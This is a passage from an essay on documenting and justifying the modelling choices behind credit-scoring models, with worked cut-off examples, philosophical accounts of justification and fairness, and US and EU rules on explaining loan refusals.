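Internal auditors can see training data and early versions of a model that outsiders rarely see, and they can recommend abandoning a product before it hurts anyone. But they work for the company they audit, and their judgments can be only as exact as its principles. If a lender's only principle is "we lend fairly", an auditor cannot tell whether a cutoff score of 600 or 620 complies with it. Raji and colleagues also advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists. "Which groups did you compare, and what did you find?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Did you consider fairness?"

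Cobbe, Lee and Singh propose reviewability, which covers the whole life of a system, from the decision to commission it to later investigations. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly judge whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. An organisation would record the alternatives it dismissed, its managers' approvals, and how it defined and measured fairness. It would also record what its staff actually do, since a manual might tell loan officers to respect the cut-off while they routinely approve people who score just below it.

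Selbst and Barocas want builders to document the values and constraints that shaped the problem, how these affected the model's design, and how people use the model's outputs to reach final decisions. At CarCorp, such a record would have shown that the price of data was about to determine who heard from a dealer.

### What organisations write down

In practice, documentation contains much less than these proposals call for. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements, mainly from published guidelines, and looked for them in ten public model cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the other five together covered 11.

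All ten cards had information about the quality of the model's data, training or results. None discussed a trade-off between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness. The cards contained almost nothing about fairness, and only one gave contact details for a group of developers.

The sample is small, and most of the ten cards describe general-purpose models that other people will build on. A lender's internal files may be better. Still, half of these cards were supposed to be good examples, and developers had chosen to publish all of them.

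Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of their organisations, 87% recorded information about their systems automatically, and 47% kept some records by hand. When people described what their organisations recorded while building a system, 13 mentioned how it operated or how people used it, nine mentioned its design, and one mentioned the sources of its data. The researchers reported no category for the reasons behind choices. These were optional written answers, so the counts don't show how common each type of record is. Only 15% of respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should, which suggests that few thought reasons were missing from the records.

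A duty to give reasons doesn't always produce informative ones. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 statements that online platforms had issued under EU law after restricting a user's post or account. Of these, 18 contained no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so another reader might count differently. Lending differs from content moderation, but a credit committee could also write "in line with policy" without explaining its choice.

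### A complete record of one cut-off

Brandes argues that someone who has only the record of a decision and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far they may rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses by asking, for each question, what a reader could no longer do if the record did not answer it.

Suppose a lender earns $500 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $4,500 on each default. Last year it had 6,000 applicants from group A and 4,000 from group B. Its cut-off is 620, and it is considering two others.

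| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 4,200 (70%) | 2,000 (50%) | 186 | $2,170,000 |
| 620 | 4,500 (75%) | 2,400 (60%) | 242 | $2,240,000 |
| 600 | 4,800 (80%) | 2,800 (70%) | 319 | $2,205,000 |

The first two rows use real outcomes. The last row uses a guess by the lender's analysts that 11% of applicants who scored between 600 and 619 would default, because the lender has never approved anyone in that range.

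With a cutoff of 600 instead of 620, the lender would make $35,000 less but lend to 700 more people, of whom 623 would repay and 77 would default. If a loan is worth $1,000 to someone who repays it, the benefits outweigh the costs as long as a default costs the borrower less than about $7,600. The lender chooses 600 and writes the following record, which covers Brandes's ten questions.

| Part of the record | Entry |
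|---|---|
| Proposal | The head of personal loans proposes lowering the cut-off from 620 to 600. |
| Why people disagreed | A cut-off of 620 earns the most, but 600 gives more people loans and narrows the gap between A and B from 15 points to 10. The collections manager dissents because the 11% is a guess. At 15%, the change would cost $175,000, and 105 of the new borrowers would default. |
| Evidence | The three options above, last year's applications, version 3.2 of the model, and the analysts' note on how they estimated the 11%. |
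| Person responsible | The chief credit officer, who read the evidence and the dissent and approved the change on 2 March. |
| Rule and reason | Company policy lets the officer give up as much as $50,000 of annual profit to widen access. She judges that a default costs a borrower about $5,000, so the benefits outweigh the harm. |
| Decision and review | The cut-off is 600 for all personal loans from 1 April. The lender will check early arrears after 12 months and review the decision fully after 36. |
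| What it doesn't establish | That the model has equal error rates for A and B, or that 600 is right for other products. |
| What has to stay true | The lender keeps version 3.2, and a default still costs it about $4,500. |
| What others can repeat | Anyone with the data can recalculate the approvals and profits. The $5,000 is the officer's judgement. |
| How to challenge it | Staff and consumer groups can send evidence about defaults or their cost to the risk committee, which must reply. |

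A typical change log would record a lower cut-off in one line, such as "2 March: cut-off 620 to 600, approved." A later reader couldn't tell from this whether the lender wanted to help more borrowers or simply to grow. The two lenders described earlier, which reached the same 90% threshold for different reasons, would also have identical entries.

The full record is also easier to challenge. A debt charity might have evidence that a default costs people closer to $9,000 than $5,000. At that figure the harm would outweigh the benefit, so the charity would have good grounds to ask for a review and could see from the record whom to ask.

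### When a complete record misleads

Software can check a form for blanks, but such checks have limits. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records. A basic check of the form's structure rejected the 51 with a missing section and accepted the other 113, including many in which an important answer was blank. Brandes designed the defects, so the proportion means little, but the test shows that people can avoid a question even when the form is compulsory. Stricter checks catch blanks and contradictions, but a person still has to judge whether an answer is specific enough to use, and nobody can tell from the record alone whether it is true.

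Records can be false. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents had seen employees resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then changing it back after the audit.

It would help if the lender wrote the record when it took the decision. Brandes points out that US courts judge a public agency on the reasons it gave at the time and distrust reasons it gives later. If the credit officer first mentioned wider access after a newspaper had criticised the lender's defaults, readers would be right to wonder whether it had been a reason for the decision. It would also help if the lender let someone outside the officer's control keep a separate record. In the example, the collections manager could write and sign his own dissent, so that the officer couldn't soften it.

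An accurate record can also fail to show which model it describes. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a company that used fourteen records of test evidence to approve the release of an AI system. The field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all fourteen, and the only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases, so nobody could confirm from these records that the company had released the system it tested.

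If a lender retrains its model, the officer's approval of a cutoff of 600 could easily stop applying, because a score of 610 might mean an 89% chance of repayment under version 3.2 and 85% under the next version. A label such as "current model" doesn't show which version the officer approved, because it stays the same when someone replaces the model. Azarang prefers a digest, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. None of the 47 software and AI release platforms in Azarang's survey recorded one by default for an AI system's full configuration.

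Credit models are usually simpler than the systems Azarang has in mind, so digests of a few files may be enough. If the cut-off is in a separate settings file, the lender needs digests of both that file and the model. Azarang calls a release justifiable only if the evidence and the approval both match what the company released. This is a useful test, but a lender could pass it with a bad reason for its cut-off.

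### Uncertainty, motives and effects

An honest record may still disclose some things and not others. Betz wants experts to disclose their uncertainty, as the lender does when it notes that the 11% is a guess. Other philosophers want them to disclose the values that motivated or influenced a choice, such as the officer's wish to widen access. A lender can also disclose how a choice may affect things people care about, and which values would justify it.

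If the officer had lowered the cut-off only to win a bonus for growth, the same 700 people would have got loans. Applicants may care more about who gets a loan than about the officer's motives, although a bonus would be a good reason to check her figures closely.

Recording motives works best for problem formulation, because builders can usually say why they chose a target and what they gave up. A lender might explain that it predicts 90-day arrears so that it can learn from recent loans, even though this counts people like Ana, who fell behind but repaid everything, as bad customers. Readers can then see that the lender put using recent loans ahead of classifying these borrowers correctly.

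Such records only partly help with the risk of error. Builders can write down that they treat a wrongful approval as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and others can object. But they can't write down an error they don't know about. The designers of one US system used patients' past health spending to measure how much care they needed. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that this put Black patients at a disadvantage, because less had been spent on their care than on the care of other patients who were equally ill. The designers could have given a sincere and sensible reason for using spending, such as that the data were plentiful. To discover the problem, someone had to compare spending with a separate measure of illness.

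Records of motives hardly help when a trained model does something that nobody foresaw, because nobody chose it and there is no motive to record. A system for classifying skin lesions learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions next to one. Something similar could happen in lending. If one branch stopped filling in the field for an applicant's work phone number in the same year that the town's main factory closed, a model might learn that an empty field predicts default and give lower scores to reliable applicants in other towns whose field is also empty.

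A lender therefore needs to record the measured effects of its choices as well as the reasons for them. Suppose that 36 months later, when all the loans from the first year at the new cut-off have run for at least two years, the lender looks at the 700 borrowers it would previously have refused.

| | New borrowers | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 33 (11%) | 33 (11%) |
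| Group B | 400 | 44 (11%) | 64 (16%) |

The change has cost the lender $135,000 instead of $35,000, and the extra defaults are all in the group it most hoped to help. The reviewer finds in the analysts' note that they assumed people with the same score would repay equally often in both groups. She now knows which assumption failed, who made it, and who warned that the figure was a guess. Without the record of defaults, the lender would still believe it had widened access at a modest cost, and without the recorded reasons, it would know something had gone wrong in B but not where to start looking.

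The lender could compare its guess with the outcome only because it approved these people. A lender that becomes stricter needs other evidence, such as whether the people it newly refused repaid loans from other lenders. Otherwise, its review will show only that defaults fell.

### Nobody can record everything

Building a model involves hundreds of choices, and nobody has time to write ten entries about each. Cobbe, Lee and Singh warn that recording everything is often impractical, takes up a lot of storage and can hide what matters by giving reviewers too much to search through, which a company could even do on purpose. They recommend keeping only information that is relevant, accurate, in proportion to what reviewers need and understandable to the people who will use it.

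This advice doesn't cover which choices a lender should record. A lender can use the multiverse method described earlier to find the decisions that change the results most, and a small random sample of models may be enough. The lender could then write full records for those decisions and use software to log the rest.

The method still needs judgement, because it compares only the options that somebody lists. CarCorp's staff wouldn't have listed the line at 500 if they hadn't noticed that it was a choice. Some choices are also hard to vary. A lender that stored only whether customers fell 90 days behind can't test the effect of predicting lifetime profit instead. And the result depends on which effect the lender measures. A choice might barely change the gap between two groups but still determine whether thousands of people in both get a loan.

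It would be sensible for lenders to keep full records of the target, the choice of past applicants, the fairness measure and the cut-off whatever the analysis shows, and of any other decision that turns out to have a large effect. Lenders make these choices for every model, but writing four or five records of a page or two is little work compared with building the model.

Some important choices will still have no record, and a lender may notice this only when it investigates a gap in its approvals. If it then writes a record, it should use the current date and state that nobody wrote down a reason when the choice was made. Otherwise, a later reader may mistake the new reasons for the original ones.

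## What would justify a choice, and to whom

The lender that lowered its cut-off from 620 to 600 recorded who approved the change, what evidence she had read and why she thought it worthwhile. A reader could believe the whole record and still think the lender should have kept the old cut-off. Traceability helps people find the reasons behind a choice, but they still have to decide whether the reasons are good.

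The argument's third premise is that lenders owe an account of their modelling decisions to the people affected and to supervisory authorities. The fifth is that this account should include a justification. Both premises depend on what counts as a good reason and who is entitled to hear it.

### Explanation, motive and justification

An explanation of a choice describes how it came about. Here, the chief credit officer read her analysts' estimate of defaults and approved the lower cut-off. A motive is what moved the person to make the choice, such as the officer's wish to widen access to credit or her hope of a bonus. A justification shows that the choice was acceptable. Her justification was that the extra loans would do borrowers more good than harm, and that this net benefit would exceed the lender's lost profit.

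This justification doesn't depend on the officer's motive. When the lender checked its results after 36 months, 97 of the 700 new borrowers had defaulted instead of the expected 77. By the officer's own figures, the 603 who repaid had gained $603,000, but the defaulters had lost $485,000 and the lender $135,000, so the total loss of $620,000 exceeded the gain. Her values hadn't changed, but her justification had failed because the estimate of defaults was wrong. She may still have been right to rely on that estimate when she had nothing better.

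Huang and Grote distinguish epistemic justification, which concerns whether a model's output is reliable, from moral justification, which covers matters such as fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. They point out that an unreliable model will almost inevitably be morally unjustified too. They also put the burden of proof on the developers and the lender. An applicant who contests a refusal has to find the mistake in it, but she doesn't have to prove the whole model unreliable before the lender has to defend it.

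### Why a private lender would owe anyone a justification

People don't normally owe a neighbour reasons for refusing to lend him money. A lender might say it doesn't owe applicants reasons either, since nobody has a right to a loan and a refused applicant can try elsewhere.

The comparison is weak because the lender applies one rule to thousands of people, and other lenders often rely on the same credit records and generic scores, so an applicant refused by one may be refused by the rest. Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* draws on two more general principles. One is that it is normally wrong to impose a significant risk on people without their consent. The other is the democratic principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through others.

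Consent fits lending less well than criminal justice, Wong's main example. A refused applicant misses an opportunity but faces no new danger, and an approved one has agreed to the loan. Being affected is a better basis for a claim, but a great many people are affected, including other borrowers, who may pay higher interest if defaults rise.

The people with a claim on the lender also need different things from it. Shareholders can ask why the officer gave up $35,000 of their profit, and the lender can answer by citing the policy that let her give up as much as $50,000. An applicant who scored 595 wants to know why the lender considers her too risky and why the facts behind her score should count. A supervisor can inspect data and code that the lender won't publish, so it can check reasons that the applicant has to take on trust. The public has an interest in patterns, such as whether one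 district gets far less credit than another.

A lender may satisfy its shareholders by showing that a choice is the most profitable one, but this gives a rejected applicant little reason to accept the decision. Loi and colleagues count profit among the goals that a company can defend in public, because market economies rely on it to encourage useful investment and risk-taking. This defence works only to the extent that the lender's pursuit of profit gets money to people who can use it and repay it, which others can check.

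The third premise therefore seems right about applicants and supervisors. How much a lender owes the general public depends on how easily people can borrow elsewhere. Huang and Grote make a related distinction between public institutions and private companies. In their view, public institutions have to show that they use their power legitimately, while people may want more specific assurances from private companies, for instance that a hiring model works equally well for different groups.

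### Publishing the design

Loi and colleagues address their justification to anyone willing to judge the system impartially, whether or not it has ever refused them anything. Under their proposal, design publicity, the lender would publish:

- its values, meaning what the model is for and which limits it must respect, such as earning a profit without discriminating
- their translation into something measurable, such as "no more than 90 days overdue within 24 months" for repayment and equalized odds for fairness
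- the model's performance on these measures, including how the lender tested it and how much of one goal it gave up for another
- proof of consistency, meaning that it applied the same rules to everyone

The translation includes choices such as the 90-day target, which classed Ana as a bad customer although she repaid everything. In an example from Loi and colleagues, a company trains a stadium's face-recognition system for overall accuracy, and so treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. Once the company publishes this choice, a security expert can object to it.

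Loi and colleagues want a lender to expose its choices to criticism so that people can correct them. They don't expect the lender to persuade everyone, and publishing a choice doesn't make it right. They also make a bolder claim about what follows when the choices are good.

Loi and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions, and that we should judge institutions by their general tendencies rather than by each result. They treat an algorithm as a kind of institution whose design goals play the role of the principles of justice. In their view, if the goals are justified, the algorithm achieves them well enough and the lender applies it consistently, then every decision is justified, including those based on wrong predictions.

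With a cut-off of 620, the lender refused 700 people a year who scored between 600 and 619, and it estimates that 623 of them would have repaid. On this view, if the cut-off is justified, so are all 623 mistaken refusals. One of these people might ask the lender to make an exception. Loi and colleagues answer with the example of a hospital that uses software to allocate scarce treatment by lot. When the head physician's son needs the treatment, the staff bypass the software. An exception for him alone is favouritism, and an exception for everyone who wants one would defeat the purpose of the lottery.

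The main objection comes from Rawls's own work. In *A Theory of Justice*, he contrasts a series of fair bets with a criminal trial. Any result of the bets is fair because there is no other standard for it, but a properly run trial can still convict an innocent person. Lending looks more like the trial, because there is a right answer, at least in hindsight, and the 623 people got the wrong one. Loi and colleagues could reply that repayment depends partly on what borrowers freely choose to do later, so there may be no fact about whether they will repay when the lender decides. This helps with some cases, but not with Dina's if she missed her payments while she was in hospital, because that had already happened and the lender could have asked about it.

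Consistency doesn't settle her case either, because a lender can be just as consistent in ignoring missed payments for everyone who was in hospital as in counting them for everyone. Two equally accurate models, each justified and used consistently, could also produce opposite decisions about her. The Rawlsian argument can show that a lender was entitled to refuse her, but not that it should have.

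Retraining adds another problem, because the same person may get a different answer in April than in March. Loi and colleagues think a lender should at least announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance. A lender that retrains every month for tiny gains would struggle to give that justification.

### Reasons that people with different values can accept

Suppose a lender refuses loans to unmarried couples who live together because its founder's religion condemns them. The lender could publish this goal, measure it precisely and apply it to everyone. Loi and colleagues would object that the goal has to be one a reasonable person might want to see promoted. But they leave open whether the standard should come from common morality, philosophy, law or the principles of a particular society.

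Political philosophers developed the idea of public reason for disagreements of this kind. People in a free society have different religions and moral views, and no single view will persuade everyone. Rules that bind them all should therefore rest on principles that every reasonable person could accept, such as equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity. Public reason rules out the founder's policy, because people outside his religion have no reason to accept it. It also limits applicants' complaints. If the lender used to favour members of the founder's church and then stopped, those members couldn't reasonably complain about losing the advantage.

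The same test applies to standards of evidence. Suppose applicants who type their names without capital letters default more often. One person may think a reliable correlation is enough, while another thinks a lender should judge people only by things that help cause default. Both views are reasonable, so the lender can't settle the matter just by citing its statistics.

The main difficulty with public reason is that it is easier to use for ruling out bad reasons than for deciding between good ones. Someone can defend a cut-off of 600 because it widens opportunity, or 620 because it protects people from debt. Supporters of demographic parity and of equalized odds can both appeal to equality of opportunity. Reasonable people can accept all of these reasons, but the lender still has to choose a cut-off and a fairness criterion.

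A lender may also object that public reason was meant to restrain governments, which can force people to obey, whereas no bank can force anyone to borrow. The objection is stronger for a small lender with many competitors than for one that supplies most of a town's credit.

### A fair process for choosing

When good reasons support several options, the lender can at least choose between them fairly. Wong adapts a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for health insurers and public health services that can't pay for every treatment. Patients' claims conflict, and no agreed principle ranks them. Wong sees the same problem with fairness measures, because a model normally can't satisfy all of them. The procedure has four conditions:

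- Publicity: the lender publishes its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language what the choice does and which groups gain or lose by it.
- Relevance: the lender relies on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant if they were looking for terms they could all accept. Involving many kinds of affected people helps to test this.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the choice, and the lender revises it when new evidence or arguments appear.
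- Regulation: a public authority makes sure that the lender meets the other conditions.

Daniels and Sabin meant the procedure for private insurers as well as public bodies, so it transfers to private lenders fairly easily. Wong acknowledges that legitimacy is harder for companies to achieve, because they answer directly to shareholders and only indirectly to everyone else.

A vote wouldn't be enough to justify a choice. Wong discusses an experiment in which researchers asked people which facts an algorithm could fairly use, and designed the algorithm according to their answers. He objects that this only adds up preferences. A lender might learn from a vote that most people would ignore payments a borrower missed while in hospital, but not why, or what they would tell other borrowers who had to pay more as a result.

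Critics have mainly attacked the relevance condition because Daniels and Sabin never quite explain who counts as fair-minded. Wong considers a stricter version from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, in which decision-makers look for the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Decision-makers can't override those people's claims by pointing to a larger total benefit.

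Badano's version is hard to apply to the cut-off. If the lender keeps 620, the strongest complaints come from people who would have repaid, each of whom misses a benefit of $1,000. If it lowers the cut-off to 600, they come from the defaulters, who lose $5,000 each. The defaulters' complaint is stronger, which favours 620, although the officer's total favoured 600. But nobody knows beforehand who will default. By the lender's estimate, each of the 700 has an 89% chance of gaining $1,000 and an 11% chance of losing $5,000, an average gain of $340, so before the loans are made they all have a reason to prefer 600. The participants would have to agree on when to judge people's complaints before they could agree on a cut-off.

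Wong also assumes that people bring morally defensible views to the discussion. The procedure helps reasonable people who disagree, but on its own it offers little protection against a prejudiced majority.

### Setting a justification out as an argument

Whichever account it prefers, a lender has to present its justification in a form others can check. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a certain property, such as being safe enough to operate. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the method to goals such as fairness. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes assurance cases for AI in *Annexe 5*, guidance that is currently under review. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* covers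 their use for products such as wellness apps.

"Our model is fair" is too vague for such a case. A lender might write this instead:

| Part of the case | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | When the model decides on small personal loans, men and women in the same financial position have the same chance of approval. |
| Claim about the system | Within each income band, men's and women's approval rates differ by less than two percentage points. |
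| Evidence | A test on all of last year's applications. |
| Warrant | Income shows who can repay a small loan, and shows it equally well for men and women. |

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. You can conclude from a knock that your friend is probably at the door only if you were expecting her at about that time. People often leave the warrant out because it seems obvious, and it is often the weakest part of the argument. A reader who accepts the lender's test results can still ask whether income shows who can repay.

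In one of Burr and Leslie's examples, the warrant for a fairness measure is that a representative group of experts and other affected people chose it after discussion. Wong's process would produce the same kind of reason, which gives people grounds to accept the measure as legitimate. But a critic would still want to know what persuaded the group.

There is little evidence that assurance cases make systems better. Burr and Leslie report that even safety cases are hard to evaluate, because industries write them in very different ways and the disasters they should prevent are rare. They also describe the British air force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. An independent review found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and that writing it had become a box-ticking exercise. A lender could also treat filling in the table above as a box-ticking exercise.

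### An argument about small loans

The warrant about income follows an argument researchers have published about small personal loans in Europe, usually between €1,000 and €80,000. They want standards bodies to adopt minimum ethical requirements for models that assess such loans, including a regular check for conditional demographic parity. This check compares groups' approval rates among people who are alike in certain other ways. For small loans, they choose to compare people with similar income and employment status.

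Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, all of them employed.

| | Women approved | Men approved | Women's share of approvals | Women's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 400 of 800 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Higher income | 180 of 200 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Everyone | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 45.3% | 58.3% |

Overall, women make up a larger share of refused applicants than of approved applicants, so demographic parity fails. But the two shares are equal within each income band, so conditional demographic parity holds, and the lender can attribute the whole 12-point gap to the difference in incomes.

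The argument for preferring this measure has five premises, one of which its supporters mostly take for granted.

| Premise | Kind | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same financial position should have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. | Moral | A good reason to treat them differently, such as making up for past exclusion from credit |
| A loan that people can't repay harms them, so lenders shouldn't simply equalize approval rates. | Factual and moral | Evidence that refused applicants end up worse off, for instance with more expensive lenders |
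| For small loans, income and employment status show who can repay. | Factual | Records in which men and women with the same income and employment status repay at clearly different rates |
| Lenders may treat people differently because their incomes differ. | Moral, mostly assumed | A good argument that lenders shouldn't pass on the effects of unequal pay |
| The check doesn't need repayment records, which may be biased. | Factual | Showing that the lender needs these records anyway |

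Suppose 560 of the 800 lower-income women (70%) would repay, compared with 50% of the men. The lender passes the check by approving half of each group. Only 400 women get loans, so even a perfect model would refuse 160 reliable women while approving every reliable man. The lender has to look at repayment records to find out whether this is happening, but the check was supposed to make those records unnecessary. Equalized odds would avoid this problem, but it requires the same records from the start.

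The assumption about income matters most. The researchers call the gender pay gap an example of structural injustice, yet a lender can pass their check by attributing all of its refusals to that gap. They recognise that a measure isn't enough alone and that an unjust cause gives people a reason to question the whole decision process. Someone who thinks lenders should help correct unequal pay will still want a different measure, and repayment data won't change their mind.

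Choosing what to hold constant is a moral decision as well as a statistical one. If a bank also buys an outside credit rating, the researchers would hold constant additional facts such as past defaults and the number of credit cards a person has. With each addition, the lender treats one more difference between groups as an acceptable reason for unequal results. If it adds enough facts, each comparison will contain only one applicant, so no gap can appear.

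### Reasons that come after the choice

A lender normally sees its results before it writes its justification, so it can look for a standard that its model meets. Suppose there are five defensible fairness tests, and an ordinary model has a 40% chance of passing each. If the tests were independent, the model would pass at least one of them 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the lender could still usually find a respectable argument for a model it had chosen for other reasons.

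The argument might even be sound, because a justification concerns whether a choice is acceptable, and a reason found late can still be a good one. But a late reason is weak evidence that the lender would have chosen differently if the facts had been different, so a reader should check it more carefully and ask which other tests the lender tried.

Burr and Leslie share the worry but think a team sometimes has to wait until it has all the evidence to finish its argument. Trying to connect the evidence to the claims can reveal a faulty assumption that needs more work. They recommend building the case in phases, starting with an outline of the goals and the expected evidence before anyone trains a model. They criticise audits and traceability because these tend to come "a moment too late", after people have made the important choices.

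The lender could also commit to a standard in advance. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) describes modellers who agreed with a police department on a target accuracy of around 75% before they started. They felt this helped them avoid giving up transparency for accuracy. Without a target, modellers can always argue for a slightly more accurate model that is harder to understand.

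Whether such a commitment means anything depends on what people know when they make it. The credit officer's $50,000 limit could have stopped her if the directors set it before the analysts began, but not if they set it after seeing that the change would cost $35,000. Most lenders have years of results from earlier models, so they can often guess which standards a new model will meet. An outsider could help by choosing the standard, or by testing the model on data that the lender hasn't seen.

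A lender can also commit itself to a bad standard, or learn something that makes a good one look wrong. If a debt charity shows that the officer underestimated the harm of a default, she should change her figure even though she fixed it in January. She should give the date and the reason for the change, and publish the result under both figures. Committing in advance is a good answer to the suspicion that she chose her standard to fit the result, but she would still have to defend the standard itself.

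### Rejected values and missing options

Even an honest justification may rest on values that some applicants reject. Suppose a lender refuses people with an 80% chance of repaying, partly to protect them from debt. One of them may reply that the risk is hers to take. That view is reasonable, and more data won't refute it.

The lender may not need the reason she rejects. In the earlier examples, it needs a 90% chance of repayment just to cover its losses, so it would refuse her anyway. Where several reasons independently support a choice, the lender can rely on the ones most people accept. Where the disputed value decides the result, somebody will lose the argument, because a lender that had to wait for everyone to agree would never lend. Wong's process gives that person a hearing and a chance to reopen the question, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

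People may also accept all the lender's values but never see the option they would have preferred. The officer chose between 640, 620 and 600 because her analysts had listed those cut-offs. Nobody had suggested offering smaller first loans to people who scored just below 620, which would have reduced both the lender's losses and the harm of a default. A consumer group that joined the discussion at this stage could only have argued about which of the three cut-offs to use.

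Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, raises a similar concern about governments. She argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency are both meant to empower people but leave them dependent on experts. Huang and Grote accept some dependence as unavoidable, because few applicants can test a model's reliability themselves. They propose that experts do the testing and the public receive assurance that the testing was done properly.

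That seems reasonable for the 11% default estimate, which requires statistical skill. It is less convincing for the list of options, since someone who has struggled with debt may know more than an analyst about which loans would help. A lender could ask such people for suggestions before the analysis starts, and record who chose them. Burr and Leslie also want affected people to take part throughout a project, but a lender that picks the participants can still influence what they propose.

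### Legitimate and illegitimate values

If values inevitably affect modelling, a lender needs some way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. A racist manager and a manager who wants to widen access both bring values to the cut-off. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the proposed tests into five kinds, according to what they judge:

- The values themselves. Equal treatment is legitimate and racial prejudice isn't. But people disagree about which other values belong on the list and how to rank them.
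- The consequences. Many engineers accept any value that doesn't make a model perform worse, although an accurate model can still do harm.
- The role that a value plays. On Heather Douglas's view, values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't directly be a reason to accept or reject a claim.
- Other people's expectations. A choice is legitimate if it follows standards on which others rely.
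- The whole system in which people work, which has to meet certain conditions before any value can legitimately influence the results.

Douglas's test works well for a vendor who runs 28 fairness evaluations and reports the most flattering one. The vendor's wish to sell the product has determined the finding, and the test doesn't allow values to do that. It does allow the credit officer to demand stronger evidence before she lowers the cut-off, on the grounds that defaults hurt people. The test is less helpful when the lender chooses what to predict. A lender that defines a bad loan as one more than 90 days overdue isn't accepting or rejecting a claim, so the test doesn't clearly apply.

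*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes judging all such tests by whether they lead to models that are adequate for their purpose in a particular setting. An adequate model has to fit the facts and suit its users and circumstances. One of the paper's examples is a tool that rates the sentiment of job applicants' CVs, scoring "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. The tool could measure sentiment accurately and still be a bad way to hire people, especially if candidates from some cultures write about themselves more modestly.

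This check would catch a lender that used a model built for credit cards on mortgages without asking whether it was suitable. But it works only if the purpose is acceptable. A lender that makes most of its money from late fees could build a model to find customers who will pay late for years without defaulting. The model might be accurate, easy for staff to use and adequate for its purpose. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* accepts that some purposes should be rejected outright, but rejecting this one requires a moral argument about what lending is for.

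## What the law asks lenders to explain, record and justify

A lender doesn't have to tell its critics what its lending is for, but laws in the United States and the European Union require it to explain some decisions, keep records of others and justify a few. Refused applicants get explanations, and regulators can read the records. A lender usually has to justify a decision only when somebody brings a claim or opens an investigation.

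### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules for applying it. A lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant fell short of the minimum score or didn't meet internal standards isn't enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

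Dina's lender could comply by writing "number of missed payments", without telling her how many points she lost or why missed payments count. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently. It must name the true reason even if that reason looks irrelevant, such as the age of the applicant's car. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the notice helps when a model is inscrutable, but an applicant who finds the reason nonintuitive has no right under ECOA to hear why the lender relies on it.

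Lenders also have some freedom in how they pick the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender looks for the facts on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, either for all applicants or for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose Farid applies to Dina's lender, which requires a score of 560. He earns $36,000, has missed one payment and has four years of credit history, so he scores 552.

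| | Farid's points | Average, all applicants | Average, people who just qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 72 | 100 | 84 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Credit history | 20 | 50 | 20 |

Compared with all applicants, Farid loses 30 points on credit history and 28 on income, so credit history comes first. Compared with people who just qualified, he loses 12 points on income and none on credit history. The first notice suggests that he has to wait for years, while the second points him to his income. (A raise of $4,000 would in fact get him the loan.)

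The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars about complex models. In 2022 it told lenders that they can't use an algorithm too complicated for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they can't just tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else. The circulars only interpret the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that rewrote other parts of the regulation, left the notices in place.

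### Explanations under EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. A lender may make them only if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if another law allows it. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the lender relies on consent or a contract, they can also ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

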